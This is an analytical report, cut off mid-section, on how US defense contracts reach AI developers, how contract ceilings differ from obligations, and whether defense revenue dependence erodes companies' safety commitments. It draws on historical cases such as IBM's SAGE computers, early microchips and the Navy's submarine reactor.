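# Defense procurement, AI computing capacity and the safety commitments of AI companies

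## How defense money reaches AI companies, and how much there is

The US Defense Department, or Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys artificial intelligence for office work, logistics, intelligence analysis and weapons. Many of its suppliers are established defense contractors. Others are developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which earn most of their money from consumers and businesses. In public safety commitments, these developers forbid certain uses of their models or promise to test them for dangers before release. As a customer, the Pentagon has unusual power over these commitments because it can offer very large contracts and can also shut a company out of government business.

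According to one prediction, an AI company with defense contracts comes to rely on the revenue and uses it to pay for compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI models. The company then loosens its safety commitments to keep the customer. By then it has built around the customer's needs, and reversing course would be too expensive, which economists call lock-in. Each of these steps could fail independently. A company might take defense money without needing it, or need it and spend it on something other than compute. A military buyer might also ask for more testing and tighter security than the company would have provided unprompted.

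This report tests the chain against seven cases. Three date from the Cold War: IBM's air-defense computers and the first microchips; the Navy's submarine reactor; and the military standards for safe systems and secure computers. Four are current: Palantir and SpaceX; Anthropic; Google and OpenAI; and the Pentagon's own computing plans. For each case, the report covers how much money there was and what share of the company's revenue it made up, what the company built because of it, what happened to safety, and what anyone could have undone later.

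The government publishes most of its contracts, but some figures for how much defense money goes to AI companies differ more than tenfold, even when they seem to describe the same thing. Making sense of them requires some knowledge of how the Pentagon buys.

### The routes the money takes

Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a set of standard procedures and terms. Under it, an agency can agree on a fixed price when it knows what it wants, reimburse a supplier's costs when the work is too uncertain to price, or sign an indefinite-quantity contract when it does not yet know how much it will need or when. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Most of the contracts and agreements were for AI as a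 service, often through software licenses. One senior official advised agencies against tying themselves to what might turn out to be the AltaVista of AI, referring to a search engine that Google displaced. An agency that rents software can change suppliers more easily than one that has bought a warship, at least until its staff rely on one company's system and its data is stored there.

The Pentagon can also step outside the rulebook with an "other transaction" agreement. Instead of adopting standard clauses, the two sides negotiate from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) describes as a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first allowed such agreements for defense research in 1989 and later extended them to prototypes and production. For a prototype, at least one of four conditions must hold:

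- a nontraditional contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- government and industry share the cost in a specified way;
- a senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

A firm counts as "nontraditional" if it has not worked, for at least a year, on a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Its size does not matter, which is why a company as large as OpenAI qualifies. HigherGov, a commercial copy of federal contract records, lists OpenAI as both a large business and a significant nontraditional participant in the same entry.

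After a successful prototype, the Pentagon may give the same company production work without a new competition, provided it held one for the prototype. A small first agreement can therefore lead to a much larger one that rivals cannot bid on. The terms are negotiable, which also matters for safety because a company can try to write limits on the use of its model into the agreement, and the Pentagon can try to keep them out.

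The Pentagon's commitments under other transaction agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. GAO warned that the agreements' flexibility can weaken oversight of costs and reduce transparency, and found that the department does not systematically track which prototypes led to ordinary production contracts. In March 2025 the defense secretary made these agreements the default for the department's software acquisition track, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed them with four leading AI companies, for up to $200 million each.

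Cloud contracts are a third route. The largest is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 with a limit of $9 billion. It gives military offices access to Google, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, according to MeriTalk. Forrester noted in *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* that the award carried no funds, so the vendors would go on competing for each order. MeriTalk reports that orders have since passed $3.9 billion, a little over two-fifths of the limit. The contract is also an early, small example of what companies build in response to defense demand. In AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, officials at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the contract, said the providers had worked to offer hosting at higher and higher security levels, up to top secret, for which the commercial world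 had no equivalent.

An AI developer can sell through such a cloud without holding the contract itself. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes OpenAI's arrangement to reach national security customers through Amazon Web Services, which became possible after OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft to allow sales through rival clouds. In that case, the public record may show a payment to Amazon even though part of the money goes to OpenAI.

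Subcontracts hide the recipient in much the same way. Federal records distinguish a prime award, which the government makes directly, from a sub-award, which the prime contractor makes to another firm. Many of the biggest prime contractors for AI are not model developers. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as dominating total contract value. Palantir sells data-analysis software, MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and the other three mainly provide technical services. Any of them can license a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the developer's share will not appear as a prime award in the developer's name.

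### Ceilings, obligations and payments

Three amounts can describe a single contract. The ceiling is the most that the government may pay under it. In an example from USAspending, the government's public spending database, a base contract of $10 million with three optional years at $1 million each has a potential value of $13 million, even if the government never uses the options. An obligation is money that the government has legally committed to pay, and an outlay is money that it has paid. Obligations can grow or shrink. According to USAspending's *Federal Spending Guide* (2023), an agency may cancel part of one when, for example, a project costs less than expected.

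The Pentagon can announce far more money for an agreement than it commits to spend, as its first large agreement with OpenAI shows. In June 2025 it announced an agreement worth $200 million for prototypes of advanced AI. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million of this at signing. The article contrasted the agreement's one-year schedule with other technology contracts that spread a headline figure over many years and guarantee little of it. In the HigherGov entry, last modified on March 31, 2026, the end date is a year later, in June 2027, and the total obligation is still $2.0 million, 1 percent of the announced sum. The Pentagon may have paid OpenAI more under other agreements.

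The same gap appears across the whole government. On May 18, 2026, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, the third count of federal AI contracts by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026). The gap between the two totals has widened steadily from one count to the next.

| Contracts dating from | Number | Potential value | Obligations | Obligations as share of potential |
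|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $355 million | $261 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $4.6 billion | $675 million | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $91.8 billion | $7.2 billion | 8% |

In the latest period, agencies had permission to spend $91.8 billion and had committed $7.2 billion. They may never use the remaining $84.6 billion. The two totals don't show how much of the $7.2 billion agencies had already paid. Spread over two and a half years, the commitments come to about $2.9 billion a year. GAO cites a Stanford estimate that companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024. On these figures, AI contracts across all federal agencies amount to little more than 1 percent of private investment.

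Much of the growth in contract ceilings probably comes from the type of contract. Denford and colleagues found that order-dependent contracts, in which each order has its own price, account for most of the potential value. Agencies set high limits on these contracts to avoid negotiating again, so a handful of them can multiply the total potential value without a matching rise in purchases.

The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent, of the contracts' potential value. This is the study's most quoted result, and it is easy to misread because it is a share of the maximum the contracts allow, not of money spent. The department has 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, or 76 percent. Civilian agencies sign many contracts with low limits. The Department of Health and Human Services, which ranks second, has 134 contracts with a combined potential value of $138 million.

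### What the count includes and what it misses

Denford and colleagues built the dataset from federal contracts collected by the company Leadership Connect, keeping those whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Anyone can repeat this method, but it includes some contracts that aren't for AI and misses some that are.

The method overcounts when AI is a minor part of a contract. A large data services agreement that mentions AI once is counted at its full value, including consultants and ordinary software. Umbrella contracts with several winners can also be overcounted, because a database may record the shared limit once for each winner. The method undercounts when a contract's description doesn't mention AI. For example, an office that buys computing time through the Pentagon's cloud contract to run AI models may have no reason to mention them. Secret contracts don't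 appear in public data, and subcontracts are included in other firms' awards. Databases can also omit a contract's ceiling. The HigherGov entry for OpenAI gives a potential value of $1,999,999, and the $200 million ceiling appears only in the text of the original announcement.

Some of the article's figures are also inconsistent. It lists 657 Pentagon contracts in the 2024 round, but the whole dataset for that round had 489. The larger number may be a running total that includes the first round. The breakdown by industry repeats dollar amounts from the authors' earlier Brookings report, and its potential values add up to about $4.1 billion, so it cannot be a breakdown of the $91.8 billion total. Neither problem affects the two headline totals, but both are reasons to treat the finer detail with caution.

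Estimates of AI spending depend heavily on method. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, from a firm that sells market information to contractors, puts defense AI obligations at $4.0 billion and civilian ones at $1.6 billion over three fiscal years. Per year, that is more than four times the Brookings figure for the overlapping period of 2022 and 2023. Deltek also found that defense obligations grew by only 1 percent over the three years while civilian ones grew by 20 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden surge confined to the Pentagon. Both sources show that the Pentagon is the main federal buyer, with 72 percent of obligations in Deltek's count. They also agree that commitments are on the order of a few billion dollars a year, far below the tens of billions that the ceilings suggest.

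### Budget requests

Congress has to provide this money before the Pentagon can commit any of it. The administration sends Congress a request each year, and Congress decides through appropriations how much to approve and for what purpose. An official who signs a contract before the appropriation exists generally breaks the law. Requested money is therefore further from being paid to a company than money under a contract ceiling, yet the press often reports requests as spending.

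The figure most often given for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026 is $13.4 billion. It comes from the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, where a reporter asked for the total AI request and a senior official answered with the new budget line for "autonomy and autonomous systems". That line included $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for vessels on the water, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Only $1.2 billion was for "enabling capabilities" such as the software that links these machines. The department's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) labels the same sum "Autonomous & Remotely Operated Systems", so part of it buys craft that people steer from a distance. The line also leaves out AI elsewhere in the budget, such as the $200 million the official mentioned for automation and AI to speed up the department's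 financial audits. The $13.4 billion is therefore far too high as a measure of what AI developers might earn, and the $1.2 billion for enabling capabilities is a closer, if rough, guide.

The request also depended on a bill that Congress had not yet passed. Of the $961.6 billion that the Pentagon sought for fiscal 2026, $113.3 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon formally unveils $961.6 billion budget for 2026, with reconciliation help* (2025) noted that an official did not disclose a fallback plan. Congress passed the bill that summer.

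The next year's plan repeated it on a larger scale. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics. DefenseScoop (2026) compares this with $13.4 billion the year before, although the newer category covers more. *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that parts of the administration's modernization plan assumed about $350 billion for defense from another reconciliation bill, which senior Republican appropriators were resisting by July 2026. Lackey adds that commands mostly buy AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, where it competes with training and repairs, and that the war with Iran had drained those accounts. His company, Onebrief, sells military planning software and would gain from the dedicated funding he calls for. His facts about the accounts still help in judging the large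 requests, because an AI strategy can have the president's full support and lack money for software subscriptions.

### Revenue share and revenue dependence

A company's revenue share is its sales to the Pentagon divided by its total sales. Some companies report only their total government sales, which then have to be used in place of Pentagon sales. The share depends heavily on whether the calculation uses a contract's ceiling or the amount obligated. Breaking Defense calculated that OpenAI's $200 million agreement equaled 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that the company then claimed. Using the $2 million obligation instead of the ceiling gives 0.02 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the first better supports the argument that defense money matters to OpenAI.

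Revenue dependence differs from revenue share. A company depends on defense revenue if losing its defense sales, and any other sales that would be lost with them, would seriously harm it. Suppose Company A sells $10 billion a year, including $200 million (2 percent) to the Pentagon and $2 billion to defense contractors that would drop A if the Pentagon blacklisted it. A also owes $9 billion a year on leases for data centers and chips. If it lost the Pentagon and those contractors, its revenue would fall to $7.8 billion, less than its lease payments. Company B sells $100 million a year, including $30 million to the Pentagon, and has costs of $60 million. Without the Pentagon, it would still take in $70 million and make a profit. A is therefore more dependent on defense revenue than B, although the Pentagon's share of B's revenue is fifteen times as large.

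The assumption about blacklisting has a precedent. In early 2026 the defense secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Winning or losing a defense contract can also affect commercial sales, which defense figures leave out, because large corporate clients often take sensitive government work as a sign of reliability, according to the report carried by LexisNexis. Compute adds to the exposure because its costs are largely fixed in advance. A company with long leases can fail after losing a fifth of its revenue, a loss that one with few commitments would survive by shrinking. Judging a company's dependence on defense money therefore requires looking at its costs and contracts as well as its sales.

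A company might also move toward its military customer for reasons other than dependence. Its leaders may share the government's aims, or may want favors unrelated to contracts, such as lighter regulation. Political alignment means that a company's public positions, lobbying and political spending agree with the wishes of the government that buys from it. Dependence can produce alignment, but a company with no defense sales can also be closely aligned. If a company drops a restriction shortly after signing a contract, the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether dependence was the reason. It helps to know whether the company had changed its positions before the money arrived, and whether competitors without contracts changed theirs too.

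### Two kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is a company's public or contractual promise to limit how its AI is used, or to test and secure it before release. Promises to limit use are called use restrictions. OpenAI had one in force when it signed its June 2025 agreement. A company official told Breaking Defense that all uses had to comply with policies that forbade developing or using weapons with OpenAI's models. Under a contract with "any lawful use" terms, by contrast, the government may use a model for anything the law allows, and the company adds no limits of its own.

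Promises to test and secure a model apply regardless of who uses it. A company may promise to check before release whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft. Military customers have reasons to want these promises kept, since a stolen model could help an adversary and an unreliable one could endanger the troops who rely on it. Use restrictions, by contrast, limit what the customer may do with the model. The same contract might therefore lead a company to drop a ban on weapons work and to tighten its security, and readers would miss both changes if they were given only a single verdict on whether safety rose or fell.

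Outsiders can also check use restrictions more easily than commitments on testing and security. A use restriction is usually in a published policy, so anyone who compares versions can see when the company deletes a sentence, although the contract may contain exceptions that the policy does not mention. Testing and security happen inside the company, which can cut the staff, time or computing power behind a promise without changing any published text.

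## IBM's air-defense computers and the first microchips

Between 1945 and 1960, the US government paid for roughly three-quarters of all work on computers, according to *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), a National Research Council history of public funding for computing. The Cold War was the main reason. Federal AI contracts today are tiny compared with private investment in AI, so if defense money makes technology companies dependent, the effect should be easier to find in the 1950s and 1960s, at IBM and the companies that made the first microchips.

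### From a flight simulator to SAGE

In 1944 the Navy wanted a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft, because until then each new design had needed its own simulator. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), judged that analog computers could not keep up with a pilot in real time. By early 1946 he had decided to build a general-purpose digital computer, Whirlwind, instead. He first budgeted $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 he estimated the cost at almost $3 million. In 1949 Whirlwind took up nearly 65 percent of the mathematics research budget at the Office of Naval Research, which later planned to cut the project's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000.

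After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired a committee on air defense, pressed the Air Force to prepare for a bomber attack. He realized that a computer fast enough to run a flight simulator could also process radar reports as they came in, and he persuaded the Air Force to rescue Whirlwind by funding it. The Air Force eventually spent $13.8 million on Whirlwind, compared with the Navy's $3.6 million. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to develop the full air-defense network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE).

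The network's main sites were called direction centers. Each took in data from more than 100 sources, mostly radars on the ground, in aircraft and on ships. Operators tracked aircraft on screens, identified them and could send interceptors after them. Each center had two computers, one on standby in case the other failed. MIT and IBM designed the computers together, and IBM built all 56. IBM earned over $500 million from the work, and 7,000 to 8,000 of its employees worked on it at the peak.

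IBM's earnings were only about 4 to 6 percent of the cost of SAGE, which the National Research Council puts at $8 billion to $12 billion. Burroughs, Western Electric, RCA and AT&T also worked on the system. The Air Force got much less for its money than it had planned. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a history of American air-defense systems, describes a December 1955 schedule for 46 direction centers by 1961, at a total cost of $1.161 billion. The Air Force built 22 by his count, or 23 by the National Research Council's. When the last one opened in 1963, the Air Force had already closed five others. The Soviet Union had by then put its money into missiles instead of long-range bombers, so SAGE had few bombers to intercept and its centers were easy targets for missiles.

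### How much IBM depended on the Air Force

Air Force contracts, including work on SAGE and the B-52 bomber, appear to have brought in over half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing in the 1950s. Electronic computers were a new line for IBM, which had built its business on punched-card office machines, so the contracts made up a smaller share of its total revenue. Some accounts credit SAGE with half of IBM's total revenue in that decade, but that claim is less well supported.

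IBM depended on the government more for research than for sales. Federal contracts paid for more than half of its research and development (R&D) in the 1950s, and for about 35 percent as late as 1963. Without the Air Force, IBM would still have had its punched-card business, but it would have lost much of the research behind its next products and most of its sales in computers, the part of the company that was growing.

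IBM's earlier history shows that political alignment does not prove dependence. Thomas Watson Sr., IBM's head, backed Franklin Roosevelt's campaign for president and stayed loyal to him after most business leaders had turned against the New Deal. Watson's support began before IBM had much government business. According to Haigh (2009), in *Computing the American Way*, the government accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of IBM's revenue between 1930 and 1932. The Social Security Act of 1935 then created an enormous demand for record-keeping machines, and by 1940 IBM's revenue was more than double its 1935 level. Haigh notes that Watson's support for Roosevelt was in his firm's interest, but it did not protect IBM from the Justice Department, which continued an antitrust case it had filed in 1932 and won in the Supreme Court in 1936.

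### What IBM learned from SAGE

Whirlwind's most valuable result was a new kind of memory. Forrester had started with electrostatic tubes, which stored each bit as an electrical charge and proved expensive and unreliable. He replaced them with magnetic cores, small rings that store a bit by the direction of their magnetization. By 1953 Whirlwind ran entirely on core memory and could reach any piece of data in nine microseconds. Core memory remained the standard for computers until 1973. MIT licensed the design to IBM's competitors, including Univac, RCA, General Electric and Burroughs, and earned $25 million in royalties on sales outside the government.

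Through SAGE, IBM also learned real-time computing, in which a machine has to respond to events as they happen. Air-defense centers needed this to track aircraft, and airlines needed it to sell seats from many offices at once. IBM drew heavily on SAGE for SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964.

The size of the SAGE order also mattered. Government laboratories usually bought computers one at a time or in small batches. The National Bureau of Standards ordered the first three Univac machines, for example, and IBM built only eight of its Stretch supercomputers, half of them for nuclear weapons work. SAGE gave IBM's engineers and factory staff 56 large machines to learn from as they worked out how to make and maintain a complex computer in quantity.

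Even a small guarantee from the government could lead IBM to invest. In the early 1950s it built its 701 computer, the "Defense Calculator", partly because it was assured that the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one.

Volmar doubts the common argument that these benefits made SAGE a success. Much of that argument comes from the engineers and managers who built the system, and he calls their list of benefits an after-the-fact rationalization, since no one at the Air Force had set out to train programmers or found an industry. He quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who held that SAGE would not have worked as a defense but did work as industrial policy. Edwards's distinction is useful for judging what defense money does to a supplier, because IBM kept its earnings and engineering experience whether or not the Air Force could have stopped a bomber.

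### Who bought the first microchips

An integrated circuit puts transistors, other components and their connections on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working version in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out in 1959 how to make one without wiring the parts together by hand. The armed services had been paying for other ways to shrink electronics. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a study of the government's part in the microelectronics industry, lists $26 million that the Army spent on its "micromodule" program, a Navy program in thin-film circuits, and an Air Force program in "molecular electronics". Kilby's invention came from none of these programs. He worked without government funding, though he knew the military was interested.

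In *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command account from the mid-1960s, General B. A. Schriever attributed the "birth and explosive growth" of integrated circuits to Pentagon policy, Air Force management and the response of industry. His claim about their growth is better supported than his claim about their birth. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract after Kilby's demonstration, and government orders then supported the industry while private customers held back. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers.

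Two decisions in 1962 moved the circuits into large-scale production. NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo moon program would use them, and soon afterward the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both had strong reasons to pay for something small, light and reliable. Equipment made of thousands of separate components often failed at the connections between them.

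The economist John Tilton estimated the government's share of purchases in a 1971 study, and Slomovic reproduces his figures. Sales to everyone else are total shipments minus the government's purchases.

| Year | Government share of integrated circuit shipments | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Sales to everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
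| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

This share includes NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission and other civilian agencies, though writers often call it the military share. The difference is large in the early years. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) found that Apollo alone used 60 percent of American integrated circuit production in 1963. The Minuteman II missile overtook it as the largest single user by 1965, according to *1962*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's timeline of the semiconductor industry. In April 1965, BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* reported that a division of North American Aviation, the company responsible for the missile's guidance, had ordered $16 million worth of circuits. That order equaled a fifth of all shipments that year. The military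 was an essential customer for the early chipmakers, but NASA did at least as much to get them started.

### How a first buyer lowers the price for everyone else

A first buyer is a customer that buys a new technology in quantity before it is cheap enough for others. Its orders matter because chipmakers learn by producing. They waste fewer circuits, fit more onto each slice of silicon and find cheaper ways to assemble them. Slomovic gives a measured example from the 1970s, in which the price per bit of one type of memory chip fell to 68 percent of its previous level each time the total quantity ever produced doubled. As a formula, this is

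P(Q) = P₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^−0.556

where P₀ is the price when makers have produced Q₀ units, P(Q) is the price when they have produced Q, and the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 0.68.

Suppose a circuit costs $32 after the first 100,000 are made, and a maker of office computers will pay no more than $7 because separate transistors would do the job for that price. Under the formula, the price falls to $21.76 at 200,000 circuits, $14.80 at 400,000, $10.06 at 800,000 and $6.84 at 1.6 million. If every customer had the computer maker's limit, nobody would buy at $32, production would stop at 100,000, and the price would never fall. A missile program will pay $32 because a heavier guidance system would raise its other costs by more. If it buys the next 1.5 million circuits as the price falls, it spends about $17.5 million, roughly $7 million more than they would have cost at the final price. The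 computer maker can then buy at $6.84 without having paid any of that extra $7 million.

Actual prices followed a similar path. The Navy agreed to pay Texas Instruments $1,000 each for 64 of Kilby's early circuits. In 1962 the MIT engineers designing the Apollo computer bought 100 circuits from Fairchild at $43.50 each, and the nearly 200,000 circuits for the computer's first version cost an average of $20 to $30. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) projected that the industry's average price would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970. The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted in FedTech Magazine's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), says a chip cost $32 in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971. If prices fell at the same rate as those of memory chips, a drop from $32 to $1.25 would take a little over eight doublings of total output, or about a 340-fold rise. This is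 plausible, because the value of yearly shipments grew 78-fold between 1962 and 1968 while each circuit was getting cheaper.

The orders also lowered costs in more specific ways. In 1963 Fairchild could not keep up with Apollo's demand because too many of its circuits came out faulty. Ed Porter, a technician, suggested growing layers of silicon on the wafer, as manufacturers already did for transistors. The yield of good circuits rose more than 25-fold. The government also paid companies while work was in progress, which gave small companies cash. It required more than one supplier for each part, which spread knowledge between companies.

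Commercial customers were soon buying nearly the same product. In May 1964, the trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported on low-priced "industrial" circuits that, according to Fairchild, matched its military ones except for their operating temperature range. Most of what the company had learned from making circuits for missiles and spacecraft applied directly to circuits for offices.

It is hard to tell from the history how much of this would have happened without the government. Slomovic sees the appeal of the argument that the telephone network and the growth of computers would have created the industry a few years later anyway, since companies made the main inventions with their own money. But she adds that private companies may have looked for commercial uses only because military orders had already produced a working chip.

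### How the dependence ended

IBM and the chipmakers stopped depending on military work without having to give it up. Government purchases of integrated circuits rose every year from 1962 to 1968, from $4 million to $115 million. The government's share fell because sales to everyone else grew from nothing to $197 million. The same thing happened with semiconductors as a whole, including single transistors. The government bought $258 million worth in 1960, or 48 percent of the total, and $275 million worth in 1970, or 21 percent.

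By the mid-1960s chipmakers had enough commercial business to turn down government work. The computer company Burroughs alone planned to buy 20 million circuits from Fairchild, and Laws reports that the leading suppliers became less interested in using scarce capacity to meet Apollo's exacting requirements. Philco, a Ford subsidiary that wanted to get back into the semiconductor business, set up a dedicated production line and supplied most of the 800,000 circuits for the second version of NASA's Apollo computer.

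At about the same time, airlines and other businesses were buying many computers, and IBM's System/360, introduced in 1964, established the computer as ordinary business equipment. IBM had opened its own research center in 1961, with a director, Emanuel Piore, hired from the Office of Naval Research. Federal money for IBM's research kept growing, but in the late 1960s it fell sharply as a share of the company's total research funding.

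The System Development Corporation was more exposed because it had no other large customers. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had spun it off to write SAGE's software. Air-defense work once brought the company $40 million a year, but Volmar reports that this had dropped to $15 million by 1969 and $5 million by 1971. In September 1970 the company's own SAGE computer was in the parking lot for a scrap dealer to collect.

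The Pentagon still needed American chipmakers after they had stopped depending on its orders. Military chips had to survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers had to keep making the same part for as long as a weapon stayed in service, which could be far longer than a commercial product lasted. By the late 1970s military and aerospace buyers accounted for only about 10 percent of American semiconductor sales, and few companies thought the work was worth the trouble. In 1979 the Pentagon started a program to develop very fast chips for its own use. The program's cost, initially about $200 million, had approached $1 billion by 1988. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because they feared that security rules would stop them from selling the results commercially.

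### Reliability and testing

IBM and the chipmakers were building to order for weapons and spacecraft, so they had little reason to restrict how the customer used their products. The evidence on safety is about testing and reliability, and it differs between IBM's computers and the microchips.

Government buyers raised the reliability standard for chips. The Air Force asked for circuits at least ten times more reliable than the separate components they would replace. When competing computer companies told NASA that integrated circuits were unproven, NASA required MIT to test them rigorously and inspect the suppliers' factories. Eldon Hall, who led the design at MIT, built the Apollo computer's logic from a single type of circuit, which was wasteful but let his team test that type in very large numbers. The Apollo computers flew on nine lunar and five Earth-orbital missions without a failure.

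SAGE was less reassuring. Its paired computers were an advance in reliability, but according to Edwards, the system was easy to jam, and the tests under combat conditions were "fudged" to avoid revealing its flaws. Volmar thinks that Edwards got some historical facts wrong but that his general criticism still holds. The two cases may differ because of what each customer could observe. NASA would learn within minutes if a guidance computer failed in flight, so it had a strong reason to find faults beforehand. The Air Force could not try SAGE against a real bomber raid, and officials who had staked their careers on the system had reasons to be satisfied with a favorable exercise.

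### What economists have measured since

IBM and Fairchild are famous because they succeeded, so they are poor evidence of what defense money usually does. Economists have looked for the general pattern by asking whether government research money increases companies' own research spending ("crowding in") or replaces it ("crowding out").

Public and private research spending can rise together even if neither causes the other, because governments may put research money into industries that are already growing. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen dealt with this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019; published in the Review of Economics and Statistics in 2025) by using changes in defense research budgets, which depend more on wars and threats than on the prospects of a particular industry. They compared private research spending with the government funding that came before it, using data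 on industries in many of the richer countries and on individual French firms. On average, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research in the same industry or firm. In an industry where the government spends $1 billion on research and companies spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million from the government would therefore lead companies to spend another $200 million to $240 million.

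ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, gives the effect for defense research in the 2019 version as 4.3 percent. It also calculates that $70 billion of American defense research in 2004 led to about another $70 billion of private research. This calculation applies an estimate based on budget changes to the entire budget, so it is much less reliable than the estimate itself.

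Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, offer an explanation for the effect. They matched $4.2 trillion of contracts from all federal agencies to publicly traded American companies, and found that companies with government research contracts also increased their own spending on scientific research. When a company does well on a research contract, the government often gives it the production contract without competition, so a company that expects this has a reason to invest its own money early. IBM's 701 fits the pattern, since IBM invested on the strength of a few promised sales, and so does the route from prototype to production under today's "other transaction" agreements.

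The effect has limits that matter for AI companies. Belenzon and Cioaca found it mainly in large companies that do both research and production, and only for early-stage research. It has also weakened over time, as the government has increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts. Both teams measured research spending, which is not the same as spending on compute.

### Whether military demand distorted research

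Extra research is not necessarily the research that would benefit a country most. Scientists and engineers were scarce, and those working on missile guidance were unavailable for other work. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study that concluded that companies and individuals had made nearly all the major advances in semiconductors without government research funding. Defense research had produced far fewer patents than commercial research, and a much smaller proportion of its patents had found any commercial use.

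Secrecy was another drawback of military funding. Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, feared that the military would classify the transistor, so it told the armed services about the invention only a week before announcing it publicly. It could wait that long because it had paid for the work itself. A laboratory with a military contract would have had much less freedom.

Academic computer scientists raised a similar concern about their own field. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* describes a preliminary report by a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, their professional society. The committee welcomed a nearly tenfold increase in federal support since 1976, to over $500 million a year, but questioned the influence the Defense Department had from providing a very large share of the money.

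The military wanted transistors that worked over a wide range of temperatures, which created much of the early demand for silicon when most manufacturers used germanium. Silicon later proved the better material for integrated circuits, so in that case a military requirement pushed the industry in a useful direction. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) points out that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, encouraged the scientists it funded to publish openly, and that its early computer network led to the internet. Such projects were far from any immediate military use. The same chapter adds that private companies had to spend heavily on development, factories and marketing before any of this research became a product.

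Moretti and colleagues also found that the private research that defense spending prompts makes industries more productive. That gain should have been hard to find if military priorities had badly distorted the research. But they compared higher and lower levels of defense research, so their study doesn't show whether the same money would have achieved more in civilian research.

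## The Navy's submarine reactor and civilian nuclear power

A military buyer can also influence a technology by choosing one design over its rivals. In the early 1950s the US Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, and reactors of that family now dominate civilian nuclear power. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) argued that the Navy's choice gave the design a lead over designs he considered better, and that they never caught up. His argument depends on a theory of how early purchases can decide which technology survives.

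### How early purchases can settle a market

The theory comes from another economist, W. Brian Arthur. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models buyers who arrive one at a time, choose between technologies A and B, and keep what they chose. Each purchase raises the payoff to the next buyer of the same technology, because its makers learn from experience, as the early chipmakers did.

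In one of two numerical examples in *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert supposes that half the buyers initially value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while the other half value them the opposite way. Every ten purchases of a technology raise its value to all buyers by 1. Once A leads by more than 20 purchases, even buyers who initially preferred B do better with A, so everyone buys A from then on. If buyers arrive in random order, one technology will eventually get that far ahead, but nobody can predict which. A single customer that orders the first 21 units of one technology therefore determines what everyone else buys.

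The other version shows how a worse technology can win. All buyers now have the same payoffs:

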